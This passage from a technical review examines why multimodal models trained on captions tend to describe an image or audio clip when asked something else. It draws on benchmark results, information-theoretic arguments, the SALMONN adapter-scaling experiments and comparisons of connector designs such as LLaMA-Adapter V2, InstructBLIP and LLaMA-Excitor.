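| InternVL3.5-38B | 76.1 | 42.1 | 52.3 | 23.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.6 | 10.6 | 19.1 | 2.5 |

The first column gives a rough upper limit on how often a model could be describing instead of answering. Claude Opus 4.7 got 83.1% of the available credit, so if descriptions earned no marks, it could have described the picture on at most 16.9% of the questions. The true share is probably far lower, because ordinary mistakes also lose marks. It could exceed the limit, though, if some long descriptions happened to contain the answer. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, the limit is 63.4%, which is too high to rule out much.

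Adding a rule lowers every model's accuracy a good deal. This is a weakness in following instructions, but it doesn't look like the models are describing the picture regardless of the request. GPT-5.4 followed 83.5% of the rules, which it could hardly have done without using the text that contained them. LLaVA-1.5-7B followed 19.1%. It may have ignored the rules and satisfied some by chance, or it may have used them but often failed to follow them correctly.

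On harder tasks, current models still fail most of the time. In *MMCL-Bench* (2026), a model has to learn a rule or procedure from material that includes pictures and then apply it to a new picture. GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode solved 26.5% of the 102 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 19.6%. Scores were much higher with partial credit. Many failures were near misses, such as a wrong coordinate or a missed step in a manual, which a model would make only if it were working on the task.

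Yeo and Kim didn't test Google's models. *MIBench* (2026) covers Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 80.0% overall on a smaller version of the test, ahead of GPT-5.2 (71.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (70.8%). *MIBench* isn't a test of instruction-following, so these scores are only weak evidence that the models answer what the user asks.

Small open models have improved too. *VISA* (Zeng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports MM-IFEval scores of 63.0% for Qwen3.5-9B and 62.6% for MiniCPM-V 4.5, close to GPT-4o's score in April 2025. Comparing scores between papers is risky, however, because differences of about ten points can evidently come from how a team runs the test. Zeng and colleagues give InternVL3.5-8B 56.1% on MM-IFEval, while Xiao and colleagues give it 47.1%. LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B got 39.7% from Ding and colleagues and 50.2% from He and colleagues.

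None of these studies reports how often a model describes the picture instead of answering, and apparently nobody has published that rate for any current model. Indirect evidence suggests that the leading models now rarely do this, at least on ordinary questions. Their remaining failures are mostly broken rules, misread pictures and incomplete work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models that these studies did not test.

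### A test with twenty pictures

Measuring the rate directly would not be difficult. A tester could take 20 varied photographs and give the model each one with the same five instructions:

1. Describe the picture.
2. How many people are in the picture?
3. What colour is the largest object in the picture?
4. Name the capital of Peru.
5. What is 17 plus 26?

This produces 100 answers. A description is the right response to the first instruction and the wrong response to the other four, so only 80 of the answers can be image-dominated. An answer counts as image-dominated if it meets three conditions:

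- It describes the picture and does not do what the instruction asked.
- It has much the same content as the model's answer to "Describe the picture" for the same photograph.
- It differs from what the model writes about the other photographs.

The second and third conditions apply the two-way check. A model that writes "a man standing in front of a building" for all 20 photographs fails the third. The rate is then

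rate of image-dominated answers = (answers that meet all three conditions) / 80

As a control, the tester also needs to run each instruction 20 times with a blank grey picture. If the model replies "Lima" to the question about Peru, it knows the answer and can give it with a picture present. If it replies "Quito", that suggests it doesn't know the answer. If it replies "A plain grey background", even an empty picture is enough to make it describe the picture instead of answering.

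The results below are invented. Model A tends to describe the picture instead of answering the question, Model B is poor at recognizing what the picture shows but follows instructions, and Model C replies "Sorry, I can't help with that" to everything.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Describe the picture": right, out of 20 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Questions about the picture: right, out of 40 | 18 | 12 | 0 |
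| Questions about the picture: image-dominated, out of 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated questions: right, out of 40 | 12 | 35 | 0 |
| Unrelated questions: image-dominated, out of 40 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated questions with a grey picture: right, out of 40 | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| **Accuracy on the 100 answers with photographs** | **50%** | **50%** | **0%** |
| **Rate of image-dominated answers** | **60%** | **0%** | **0%** |

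Models A and B have the same accuracy but need different repairs. Model A's rate is (20 + 28)/80, or 60%. It answers every unrelated question correctly with the grey picture but only 12 of 40 with photographs, so something in the photographs is interfering. The photographs can't be causing Model B's wrong answers to the unrelated questions, because the model does equally well without them. Model C is useless despite its perfect rate of zero, so a tester should always report accuracy as well.

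Lenient marking can hide the fault. Suppose that, of the 20 descriptions Model A gave in reply to questions about the picture, 12 happen to mention the right number of people or the right colour. Giving credit for these would raise its accuracy to 62%, but its rate of image-dominated answers would still be 60%, because the 12 would count as both correct and image-dominated. The unrelated questions don't have this problem, as a description of a market stall won't contain the answer "Lima". On those questions, 28 of Model A's 40 answers (70%) are image-dominated.

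Eighty answers are enough to show that a model like A often fails. The 95% margin of error on its 60% is about 11 points either way, and somewhat more if answers about the same photograph tend to go wrong together. A model that rarely fails needs a larger test, because one with no image-dominated answers out of 80 could still have a true rate of nearly 4%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 answers with no failures, which would take 750 photographs with these instructions.

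## Why caption training can teach a model to ignore the question

The twenty-picture test can show that a model describes pictures instead of answering, but not why. Gao and colleagues blamed the way LLaMA-Adapter combined the picture with its adaptation prompts. Other researchers have looked for the cause in the training data, and their arguments would apply to models with quite different designs.

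### A request that never changes

Suppose every training picture comes with exactly the same instruction, much like the set prompts in Gao and colleagues' caption training. As before, x is the picture, q the instruction and y the output, which in training is the correct caption. Training lowers the model's loss, which is the average of −log₂ p(y | x, q) over the examples. The loss on an example is one bit if the model gives the correct caption a probability of 1/2, and two bits if the probability is 1/4.

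Even a perfect model can't bring the loss down to zero, because people caption the same photograph in different ways. The lowest it can reach is the conditional entropy H(y | x, q), the uncertainty about the output that remains for someone who knows the picture and the instruction. A model that ignores the instruction can get no lower than H(y | x). The difference between these two limits is the conditional mutual information:

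I(q; y | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | x, q)

I(q; y | x) is how much we learn on average about the output y from the instruction q when we already know the picture x. It is also the most that a model can lower its loss by using the instruction. If the instruction never changes, I(q; y | x) is zero, and a model that ignores the instruction can do as well in training as one that uses it.

Suppose instead that half the training examples with the market-stall photo ask for a description and half ask for a shopping list, with one right output for each. A model that ignores the instruction can do no better than give each output a probability of 1/2, for a loss of one bit per example, while a model that uses the instruction can reduce the loss to zero. Here I(q; y | x) is one bit, and training pushes the model to use the instruction.

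Rewording the request doesn't teach the model to pay attention to it. In the first stage of LLaVA's training, each picture came with a randomly chosen request for a brief description, but the correct caption was the same for every request. Adding text-only instructions, such as the 52,000 that originally trained LLaMA-Adapter, doesn't solve the problem either. The model could still minimize its loss by following the instruction when there is no picture and writing a caption when there is one.

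A model can have the lowest possible loss on caption data and still write a shopping list when the user wants one. Zero mutual information therefore explains why caption training does nothing to maintain instruction-following, but not why the model loses it.

### Robots that can guess the task

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, applied the same argument to robot policies, which are models that take camera images and an instruction and output movements. People usually record the training data by repeating one task many times in one scene, so a cabinet in view nearly always means that the instruction is to open the cabinet. Mutual information is symmetric, so we can also write it as

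I(q; y | x) = H(q | x) − H(q | x, y) ≤ H(q | x)

where y is now the robot's movement. If the picture gives the instruction away, H(q | x) is close to zero and the instruction can't add much. *APT* (2026) gives the example of a drawer: if one is visible, the instruction is very likely to be to open it or close it. (Whether the drawer is already open presumably settles which.) Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, add that each recording has many frames but only one instruction, so the data vary far more in what the robot sees and does than in what people ask for.

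To find out how much the instructions mattered, Lian and colleagues trained policies without them and compared success rates in simulation:

| Test | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first four tests, the scene largely identifies the task. In LIBERO Goal, ten tasks share the same scene, and 9.8% is about what a policy would get by picking one at random.

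The table shows that a policy can often succeed without instructions, but not that a policy trained with them ignores them. The 97.4% on LIBERO Goal shows that such a policy can use them when the task requires it. Lian and colleagues claim that vanishing mutual information prevents a model from learning to depend on language beyond what the picture already conveys. That seems too strong, because the loss neither rewards nor penalises such a dependence. Their own remedy also suggests that the claim is too strong. When they added a term to the training objective that favours movements from which one could work out the instruction, success in unfamiliar simulated scenes rose from 55.2% to 66.5% with the same recordings.

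### An audio model that transcribed the question

The best evidence on how this kind of training does damage comes from audio models. In *SALMONN*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023) connected two audio encoders to Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA already trained to follow instructions. They froze Vicuna and the encoders, and trained only a connector and a LoRA adapter. Training began with speech recognition and audio captioning, then moved to a mixture of twelve tasks with about 2.3 million examples.

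SALMONN did well on the tasks in its training. When it got an unfamiliar instruction, it often wrote a transcript or a caption instead, as if the user had asked for one. Tang and colleagues call this "task over-fitting". It is the audio version of an image-dominated answer, and they counted it, which none of the picture studies above did. If a recording contained a question for the model to answer, they counted the output as a transcript when it matched the words of the question closely. For questions about background sounds, they had GPT-3.5 judge whether the model was trying to answer, and warned it that the model might just be describing the audio. They counted any story under 50 words as a failure, which is a cruder test. The share of instructions that SALMONN followed, before and after a repair described below, was:

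| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a spoken question | 29% | 98% |
| Pick out a detail, such as a time | 77% | 99% |
| Write a story based on the audio | 0% | 100% |
| Answer a spoken question using background sounds | 4% | 73% |

The mutual-information argument doesn't fully cover this case. Several of the twelve tasks used the same collection of recorded speech, with instructions to transcribe the words, write out the sounds phonetically, identify the speaker's gender or answer a question. The recording alone didn't determine the right output, so the instruction carried information. SALMONN learned to use it to choose among those tasks but still failed on new ones. Training that makes the instruction informative can evidently teach a model to distinguish the tasks it was trained on without teaching it to follow new instructions.

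Tang and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule, which splits the probability of an output into parts:

p(y | x, q) = p(y | x) · p(q | x, y) / p(q | x)

Here x can be a recording or a picture. The factor p(y | x) is how likely the output y is given only the input. The factor p(q | x, y) is how likely the instruction q is given both the input and the output, so it is high when the output suits the request. The divisor p(q | x) is the same for every output, so it doesn't affect how they rank. Tang and colleagues argue that training on transcripts and captions makes p(y | x) heavily favor short outputs that closely match the input. An answer to a new kind of request then has such a low p(y | x) that even a high p(q | x, y) can't make up for it.

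Here is an invented example with the market-stall photo and the request for a shopping list:

| Output | p(y \| x) | p(q \| x, y) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Shopping list | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Shopping list, with a higher p(y \| x) | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

The list suits the request 45 times as well as the caption does, but the model is still 20 times as likely to produce the caption. If training raises the list's p(y | x) from 0.001 to 0.05 and nothing else changes, the list becomes 2.5 times as likely as the caption. The two would be equally likely if the list's p(y | x) were 0.02, so the list can overtake the caption even while its p(y | x) is low.

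### Turning the adapter down

A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix by adding BA multiplied by a scaling factor, s, so raising or lowering s strengthens or weakens the adapter. Tang and colleagues trained SALMONN with s at 4.0 and then lowered it at test time. When s reached about 2.0, the model suddenly began to write stories and answer questions about sounds, but it did considerably worse on the tasks it had been trained on.

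This is strong evidence that SALMONN still had the ability to follow instructions. The ability remained in Vicuna's frozen weights, but the adapter was outweighing it.

Tang and colleagues also measured perplexity, which falls toward 1 as a model assigns a text higher probability. Removing the adapter completely raised the perplexity of captions from 5.0 to 40 but barely changed that of stories, which went from 2.4 to 2.2. The adapter had therefore made captions much more likely and had little effect on stories. In another comparison, SALMONN with the adapter at full strength assigned a caption a higher probability than a story, both with no instruction and with an instruction to write a story. The result with the instruction adds little, because a model that writes captions when told to write stories must assign captions a higher probability. The result without one is more informative, although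 a caption is a sensible thing to write when there is no instruction.

To repair the model, the researchers turned down the scaling factor and had SALMONN write twelve stories about audio clips. They then restored the factor and trained the model on the stories for twelve steps, one story per step. This was enough to produce the results in the "after" column above. Performance on most of the trained tasks hardly dropped. The error rate for clearly read speech stayed at 2.1%, although one measure of caption quality fell from 47.6 to 40.3.

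The twelve examples were all stories, but the model also began to answer spoken questions, so the repair must have done more than teach it one new task. It weakened the pull towards transcripts and captions in general, as the explanation from Bayes' rule would predict. Tang and colleagues then varied the repair to see which parts of it mattered:

- Long transcripts didn't work. The model still wrote no stories, so learning to write longer outputs is not enough.
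- Stories based on written text, without any audio, didn't work either. The model followed 3% of the story instructions.
- Questions about audio with long answers worked, but the model repeated itself in 4.6% of its responses, compared with 0.1% after training on stories.
- Stories with the connector frozen, so that only the adapter changed, worked about as well as the full repair.

The text-only stories failed, which fits the earlier point about text-only instructions. Text-only examples can teach a model how to write a story, but not that it should write one when it is given a recording.

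As recently as 2026, Li, Sun and colleagues weakened an adapter after training it on video captions. In *video-SALMONN-R³*, they cut its scaling setting from 256 to 32 before a further stage of reinforcement learning. They reasoned that the caption training had narrowed the model's outputs to the phrasing of captions, and that the next stage needed more variety. They report that the change made early training more stable, but give no scores for a model trained without it.

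Reducing a LoRA adapter's strength at inference does not reliably fix the problem. *Reasoning-Oriented Post-Training and Inference-Time LoRA Rescaling for Audio-Dependent Question Answering* (2026) tested a range of strengths on several fine-tuned audio models. For one family, a lower strength mainly recovered accuracy lost in fine-tuning. For another, accuracy rose at moderate strengths and fell at high ones. These accuracy scores don't show whether the models had been describing the audio instead of answering the question.

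In *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models*, Chandra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) halved the setting from 32 to 16 in versions of SALMONN that they had trained to describe how people speak, but the models still tended to overfit to the training tasks. More varied training data made a clearer difference. A version trained only on summaries of the speaker's style followed 65.6% of instructions, while one trained on six captions per recording, each answering a different request, followed 75.0%. This fits the mutual-information argument, since the second version could not tell from the recording alone which caption to write. However, a model that fails this test has usually described the wrong aspect of the voice, rather than describing the voice when the user wanted something else.

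### What Bayes' rule leaves open

Bayes' rule holds for every model, including one that follows instructions perfectly, so it can't by itself explain why a model fails.

Suppose one user in a thousand asks for a shopping list and the model always does what users ask. Averaged over all users, p(y | x) for the list is then 0.001, the same as in the failing example. But nobody who got a caption had asked for a list, so p(q | x, y) is zero for the caption and the list wins. A low p(y | x) for the list is harmless if p(q | x, y) for the caption is low enough. In the failing example, the caption won because its p(q | x, y) was as high as 0.02. If it had been 0.0002, the list would have won by 5 to 1.

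So either factor could cause the failure. The model may be too inclined to write captions, or it may connect instructions too weakly with outputs. In the extreme case, the instruction has no effect on the output, so p(q | x, y) equals p(q | x) and the equation reduces to p(y | x, q) = p(y | x). The answer then depends only on the image. Lian and colleagues derive the same result for robots.

The causal claim is that training on captions and transcripts shifts these probabilities far enough to override a new instruction. The experiments with the scaling factor and the twelve stories support this claim by showing that the adapter caused SALMONN's failures. They can't show which of the two factors was responsible, because the model has no separate component for either, and turning down the adapter changes both.

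### Details that never reach the language model

Caption training may also cause problems earlier in the model, in the connector. *Fine-Tuning Multimodal LLMs to Follow Zero-Shot Demonstrative Instructions* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023) studies a widely used type of connector that summarises each picture in a fixed number of vectors. Developers train it by having a frozen language model write captions from these vectors. The connector therefore learns to keep what a caption needs, usually the main objects, and can drop the rest without raising the loss.

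In their example, the user shows two pictures of milk cartons and asks whether the second carton is genuine. The answer depends on the logo, but the connector in InstructBLIP, an early instruction-tuned model, mostly attended to the main contents of the picture. If the connector produces the same vectors for a genuine carton and a fake one, the language model can't tell them apart, even if it interprets the question correctly, and describing a milk carton may be the best it can do.

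Their remedy, VPG-C, has the connector process the picture a second time. Halfway through the language model's layers, VPG-C takes the vector at the last position of the input, which by then reflects both the pictures and the instruction. It uses this vector to guide the connector towards details it missed, and adds the new information to the later layers. To train VPG-C, Li and colleagues found the objects the connector had most neglected, edited them with an image generator, and had the model describe the difference between the original and edited pictures.

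They tested each part of the remedy on a collection of tasks with several pictures each. Three of the seven categories were:

| Version | Relations between pictures | Questions about pictures with text | Reasoning across pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original connector | 9.3 | 32.4 | 41.3 |
| Neglected details added back by a fixed rule | 12.7 | 34.1 | 43.3 |
| VPG-C, trained on captions only | 19.1 | 39.7 | 46.7 |
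| VPG-C, trained on edited pictures | 25.9 | 44.9 | 50.3 |

Details missing from the captions accounted for some of the errors. But VPG-C improved the scores even when it was trained only on captions, so the captions can't be the only cause. Another cause seems to be that the original connector summarised the picture without guidance from the question.

Li and colleagues also noticed that some of the models they tested tended to respond to multiple-choice questions by describing the pictures instead of choosing an answer. They blamed the training that aligns pictures with text, but they didn't count these cases or check whether VPG-C made them less common. Their scoring would have hidden many of them, because it matched any free-form reply to the option with the most similar wording.

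The unrelated questions in the twenty-picture test can distinguish this account from the previous one, since a model that only lacks visual details should still answer them. In SALMONN's case, the evidence is against missing details. Lowering the scaling factor did not change the connector, and neither did one of the successful repairs, so the connector must already have been passing on enough information. That may not be true for pictures, because a transcript requires nearly every word of a recording, whereas a caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph. Both problems could also occur in the same model.

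### The input that predicts the target

The opposite fault, ignoring the picture, may have a similar cause. In their September 2026 review, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar suggest that both faults occur because a network weights each input by how well it predicts the training target. People, by contrast, give more weight to whichever sense is more reliable at the time.

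The conditional mutual information I(q; y | x) measures how much the instruction q adds to predicting the answer y when the model already has the picture x. Similarly, I(x; y | q) measures how much the picture adds when the model already has the instruction. With captions, the first quantity is zero and the second is large. With questions whose answers are predictable, the first is large and the second is small. For example, suppose that 95% of training questions about the colour of a banana have the answer "yellow" and 5% have the answer "green". The question alone leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the answer, so using the picture can lower the loss by at most that amount.

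| Training data | What the instruction adds | What the picture adds | Expected fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with captions | Nothing | A lot | Neglects the instruction |
| Questions with predictable answers | A lot | A little | Neglects the picture |
| Robot recordings with one task per scene | Almost nothing | A lot | Neglects the instruction |
| Robot recordings with many tasks per scene | A lot | A lot | Neither |

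Xie and Alanwar tested the two robot cases with OpenVLA-OFT, an open robot policy. They kept the scene fixed and swapped the instruction for one describing another task possible in that scene. In LIBERO Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task, the policy followed the new instruction 97% of the time. In LIBERO Object, where the arrangement of objects reveals the task, it almost never did, and carried out the scene's usual task 97 to 100% of the time. It did so just as reliably when the instruction was gibberish. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene behaved the same way, so the same network can follow instructions in one setting and ignore them in another. These results are much better evidence of neglect than those from the policies Lian and colleagues trained without instructions, because Xie and Alanwar's policies had instructions throughout training.

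A policy can also appear to follow instructions until the image changes. *LA4VLA* (2026) reports a policy that moved in clearly different directions for two opposite instructions, as long as each was paired with its usual image. With another image from the same scene, one measure of the separation between the two sets of movements fell from 0.55 to 0.05.

Xie and Alanwar's results show that how well the image predicts the task doesn't fully explain whether a model ignores the instruction. A different policy, π0.5, followed the new instruction in 28% of the LIBERO Object trials, carried out the usual task in 30%, and completed neither in 42%. It still depended partly on the instruction even though it hadn't needed to, so the training method matters as well as the data.

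Xie and Alanwar's other result was one they didn't expect. They painted a coloured square on every training image for LIBERO Goal, with a different colour for each task, so that the picture also identified the task. If predictiveness alone set the weights, the policy should have begun to rely on the square. Instead, when the square and the instruction conflicted, it followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. They conclude that the model could already use language well enough to fit the data, so learning about the squares would not have improved the fit.

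A head start in language can't protect a model in the same way during caption training, because the instruction doesn't predict the caption and the model has to learn to rely on the picture. Nothing in the loss penalises its old responses to other instructions, so it could still keep them, but only if learning to use the picture doesn't disturb the parameters that produce them. Such disturbance was hard to avoid in LLaMA-Adapter, where the picture and the instruction-following shared the adaptation prompts and the gate.

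## Changing where and how the picture enters

If a picture and a model's instruction-following interfere with each other because they share the same vectors and the same gate, one fix is to give the picture a separate path into the model. Gao and colleagues did this in LLaMA-Adapter V2, along with two other changes. Other groups redesigned the connector, often making it more complex. LLaVA's success with a single matrix suggested instead that the simplest connector might be the safest.

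### Taking LLaMA-Adapter V2 apart

LLaMA-Adapter added the picture to the adaptation prompts in each of its top 30 layers. V2 uses early fusion instead. The picture enters only at the first of LLaMA's 32 layers, as 20 vectors of its own, and the adaptation prompts occupy the other 31.

Write v₁ to v₂₀ for the picture vectors and c₁ to c₂₀ for the attention weights that a word position gives them. The first layer adds this to the position:

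g′ · (c₁Vv₁ + … + c₂₀Vv₂₀)

Each later layer adds this:

g · (a₁Vp₁ + a₂Vp₂ + …)

The matrix V, the gate g and the prompts p differ from layer to layer. The second expression no longer contains the picture term VI. Since the picture now has its own gate, g′, training can reduce its influence without weakening the instruction-following. The picture also has its own attention weights, so a position can take more from some picture vectors than from others.

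The separation isn't complete. Whatever the first layer adds stays in the vectors at the word positions, and the later layers must process it for the model to answer a question about a picture. A very large picture contribution could still make the prompts' contributions relatively small, but it now enters once instead of 30 times.

Gao and colleagues also trained separate sets of parameters on two kinds of data, 567,000 COCO captions with their pictures and 52,000 written instructions without pictures. Training on captions updates only the projection that produces the picture vectors and the gated attention in the first layer, so it can't overwrite the adaptation prompts, however many captions there are. Training on instructions updates those prompts, their gates and some small additions to LLaMA itself.

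The additions to LLaMA are a scale, s, and a bias, b, for every linear layer, which turn y = Wx into

y = s · (Wx + b)

Training starts from s = 1 and b = 0, so the layer initially behaves exactly as before. The bias shifts the output by the same amount for every input, unlike LoRA's correction, BAx, which depends on the input. The scales and biases make up about 5 million of the 14 million parameters that V2 trains. They are meant to spread instruction-following through the whole model, so that it no longer depends on the adaptation prompts alone.

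Gao and colleagues published no experiment that tests these changes one at a time, so we don't know how much early fusion contributes. They give two accounts of the original failure. In one, they trained only the projection on captions and left the adaptation prompts frozen, yet instruction-following still deteriorated. If that is what happened, protecting the prompts from the captions did not prevent the failure, and the improvement would have come from early fusion or the scales and biases. If they trained the adapter on captions too, dividing up the training might have been enough by itself. Training eight small models, one for each combination of the three changes, would show which changes matter.

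### What V2 could do

V2's sample outputs answer the questions asked. When asked why a beach photo is beautiful, it wrote about the sunset and the lone figure on the sand. When asked which city a picture might show and what to see there, it guessed Beijing and suggested the Forbidden City and the Great Wall. When asked how to cook the dish in a photo, it gave eight steps for cooking octopus. It also gave driving advice, though the advice was poor (the car "should follow the pedestrian crossing the street", and then stop and wait).

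This is more than one would expect from the training data. V2 never saw a question about a picture during training, and text-only examples did little to stop SALMONN, the audio model, from captioning. V2's design may have limited what it learned from the captions, because caption training changed only the parts that bring the picture into the first layer. SALMONN's caption-trained adapter, by contrast, changed the language model's own computations.

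V2's descriptions fit this explanation. COCO captions are a sentence long, but V2 described a street scene in a paragraph that mentioned a backpack, a bag and several cars. Training on the captions seems to have taught V2 something about what pictures contain without teaching it the captions' style.

Still, these are selected examples. Gao and colleagues don't report how many requests they tried, or how often V2 described a picture instead of answering. Their only sizeable test of instruction-following used 80 written questions and no pictures, so it didn't measure whether a picture would interfere. GPT-4 preferred the 65-billion-parameter version's answers to ChatGPT's on 50 of those questions.

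The LLaMA-Adapter V2 paper reports a score on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote for the same picture, with more credit for distinctive words. V2 scored 122.2, compared with 145.3 for BLIP-2 and 113.1 for ClipCap. V2 and ClipCap had trained only on COCO, while BLIP-2 had trained on 129 million more images besides COCO. The results table lists the 122.2 under V2, but the accompanying text attributes it to the original LLaMA-Adapter after caption training. The text seems more plausible, since V2's samples are long paragraphs, which should match one-sentence captions badly.

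In V2's worst published mistake, it followed the instruction but misread the picture, seeing two fishermen and a labrador in a cartoon. Gao and colleagues concede that V2 lagged behind LLaVA in understanding pictures, and suggest that it lacked a separate stage for aligning pictures with text, which LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 had. Asked for the price of some opera glasses in a printed catalogue, V2 replied that the image didn't mention one. When a text-reading program supplied the words on the page, V2 gave the price as $250. It was answering the question both times. Perhaps restricting how the picture enters the model helps it follow the instruction but makes it see less well, but nobody has tested that either.

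### A connector that reads the question

LLaVA's matrix treats a picture the same way whatever the user asks. So does the connector in BLIP-2, although it is far more elaborate. This connector, the Q-Former, starts with a fixed set of learned vectors called queries, 32 of them according to *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026). The queries exchange information with one another through self-attention, then collect information from the encoder's patch vectors through cross-attention, and repeat this over several layers. The language model receives one vector per query, after a final linear projection. The picture has shrunk from hundreds of vectors to 32, and the summary depends only on the picture:

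z = f(x)

Dai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *InstructBLIP*, made one change to this. They fed the words of the instruction into the Q-Former alongside the queries. During self-attention, each query can now take in information from the instruction before it collects anything from the picture, so the summary becomes

z = f(x, q)

For the photo of the market stall, the queries could attend to the crates when the user requests a shopping list and to the man when the user asks about the apron. The frozen language model also receives the instruction directly, as in BLIP-2.

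Dai and colleagues trained a version in which the Q-Former could not read the instruction, and kept everything else the same. This makes it possible to separate the effect of their instruction tuning from the effect of the connector's design. These are the scores with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna as the language model:

| Test | BLIP-2, before instruction tuning | Tuned, connector doesn't read the instruction | Tuned, connector reads it |
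|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (questions about photos) | 38.6 | 48.2 | 49.2 |
| VizWiz (photos taken by blind people) | 25.3 | 32.4 | 34.5 |
| iVQA (questions about videos) | 27.5 | 36.8 | 52.2 |
| ScienceQA | 53.8 | 55.2 | 60.5 |
| IconQA (questions about diagrams) | 39.7 | 41.2 | 43.1 |

On GQA, tuning added 9.6 points and the change to the connector added one. On iVQA, tuning added 9.3 points and the connector change added 15.4. That 15.4-point gain was unusually large, however. With a different language model, FlanT5-XL, the connector change added 5.6 points on iVQA.

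All of these scores measure right answers. For ScienceQA and IconQA, Dai and colleagues allowed the model to choose only among the listed options, so it could not write a description. The higher scores on the other three tests could come from fewer descriptions or from a better view of the relevant details. The second seems more likely for iVQA, where the connector has to summarise four frames of video and guidance on which details to keep helps.

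Even when the connector receives the question, its summary of the picture can leave out too much. In *BLIVA*, Hu, Xu and colleagues kept InstructBLIP's Q-Former and added a second path, a plain projection like LLaVA's that passes every patch vector to the frozen language model. Compared with a version of InstructBLIP that they fine-tuned themselves, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 62.2% on spatial questions and from 37.6% to 58.0% on questions about text in photos. The second gain may overstate the design's benefit, because the original InstructBLIP had scored 50.1% on that test. On VizWiz, accuracy fell slightly, from 44.1% to 42.9%.

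### Letting the picture change only the weights

Zou, Yang and colleagues, in *LLaMA-Excitor*, took a different approach to protecting the language model. An ordinary attention layer turns its scores, S, into weights and uses them to mix the *values*, the pieces of information that the word positions pass on. LLaMA-Excitor adds a correction to the scores and leaves the values alone:

output = softmax(S + g · S′) · values

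The correction S′ comes from learned vectors and the picture. The picture can therefore only change how much each word position takes from the others. It can't add a term of its own, as VI did in LLaMA-Adapter.

The picture can't affect the first position in the input, because that position attends only to itself and its weight is one whatever the score. Later positions attend to more words, so the picture can change how those words are mixed, and small changes in each of the top 30 layers evidently add up to a lot. After training on the COCO captions alone, LLaMA-Excitor got a CIDEr score of 157.5, above BLIP-2.

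Leaving the values alone seems to preserve what the language model knows. Zou and colleagues trained several versions of LLaMA on the 52,000 Alpaca instructions and tested them on MMLU, a large set of written exam questions without pictures. Relative to the original LLaMA, the score rose by 3.12% for LLaMA-Excitor, fell by 3.02% for LLaMA-Adapter, and fell by 6.63% when they updated all the weights.

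It is less clear that LLaMA-Excitor would stop a picture from outweighing the instruction. The attention weights still sum to one, so a correction that favours some words takes weight from others, including the words of the instruction. LLaMA-Adapter prevented this by using separate softmaxes. The learned vectors and the picture also share a gate again, so LLaMA-Excitor can't turn down one without the other. Zou and colleagues tested it with pictures on captioning and on ScienceQA, where it scored 85.4%, about the same as LLaMA-Adapter. Both tasks have a fixed kind of response and the model had trained on each, so neither would show whether it describes pictures when the user wants something else.

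### The case for a simple connector

The argument for simplicity is roughly that a single matrix has little capacity to learn behaviors of its own, and that caption training can't overwrite a frozen language model's ability to follow instructions. A picture that enters as extra vectors in the word sequence also doesn't have to share adaptation prompts or a gate with anything else.

LLaVA, the obvious example, is a poor test because its builders also trained the language model on visual instructions. Gao and colleagues count 13 billion tuned parameters for LLaVA, compared with 14 million for V2. Without the instruction tuning, LLaVA did far worse with the same connector. It is also hard to say which connectors are simple. MiniGPT-4 trains only a linear layer, but *Connector-S* (2025) notes that this layer sits on top of a frozen Q-Former.

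*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) reports a cleaner test that predates all of these models. The researchers trained only a single linear layer, using only captions. The layer turned each picture into 144 vectors for GPT-J, a frozen 6-billion-parameter language model without instruction tuning. They then gave the model a picture followed by a question in a "Q: … A:" format, and kept only the first word or so of the output. For comparison, they trained their own version of an existing model, MAGMA, with the same encoder, language model and captions. MAGMA's training also adjusts the encoder and adds adapters inside the language model.

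| Accuracy (%) by number of worked examples in the prompt | None | One | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J without the picture | 20.6 | 35.1 | 37.0 |
| Linear layer only | 33.3 | 39.9 | 40.3 |
| MAGMA, with more trained parts | 24.6 | 39.3 | 41.5 |

The linear layer was trained only on captions, yet the model answered a third of the questions correctly with no examples. A model that captioned every picture would have scored close to zero, because the first word of a caption is rarely the answer to a question.

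The comparison with MAGMA is the best evidence for simplicity. Training more parts on the same captions lowered accuracy by almost nine points when the prompt contained no examples. A single example nearly closed the gap, so MAGMA could still answer questions but needed a cue, much as OpenFlamingo did. This would be expected if the adapters had become biased towards writing captions. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because MAGMA's developers had reported 32.7% without examples, close to the linear layer's score.

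The simpler design did not overcome the limits of the data. With four examples in the prompt, including the picture raised accuracy by only about three points. When Merullo and colleagues replaced the encoder, CLIP, with BEiT, which had been trained on pictures without text, accuracy with four examples fell to 31.7%, below the score without a picture. BEiT's captions often named a related but wrong object, such as another kind of vehicle, so the picture was probably misleading the model about its content.

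### A frozen model can still change its behaviour

A 2026 result undermines the idea that a frozen language model is safe behind a simple connector. Lee and colleagues trained only a connector, for Qwen3 models of several sizes and for GLM-5.2. Qwen3 can reason in writing before it answers, and a switch in the prompt turns this on. The training conversations included questions about pictures, but every response had an empty reasoning section before the answer.

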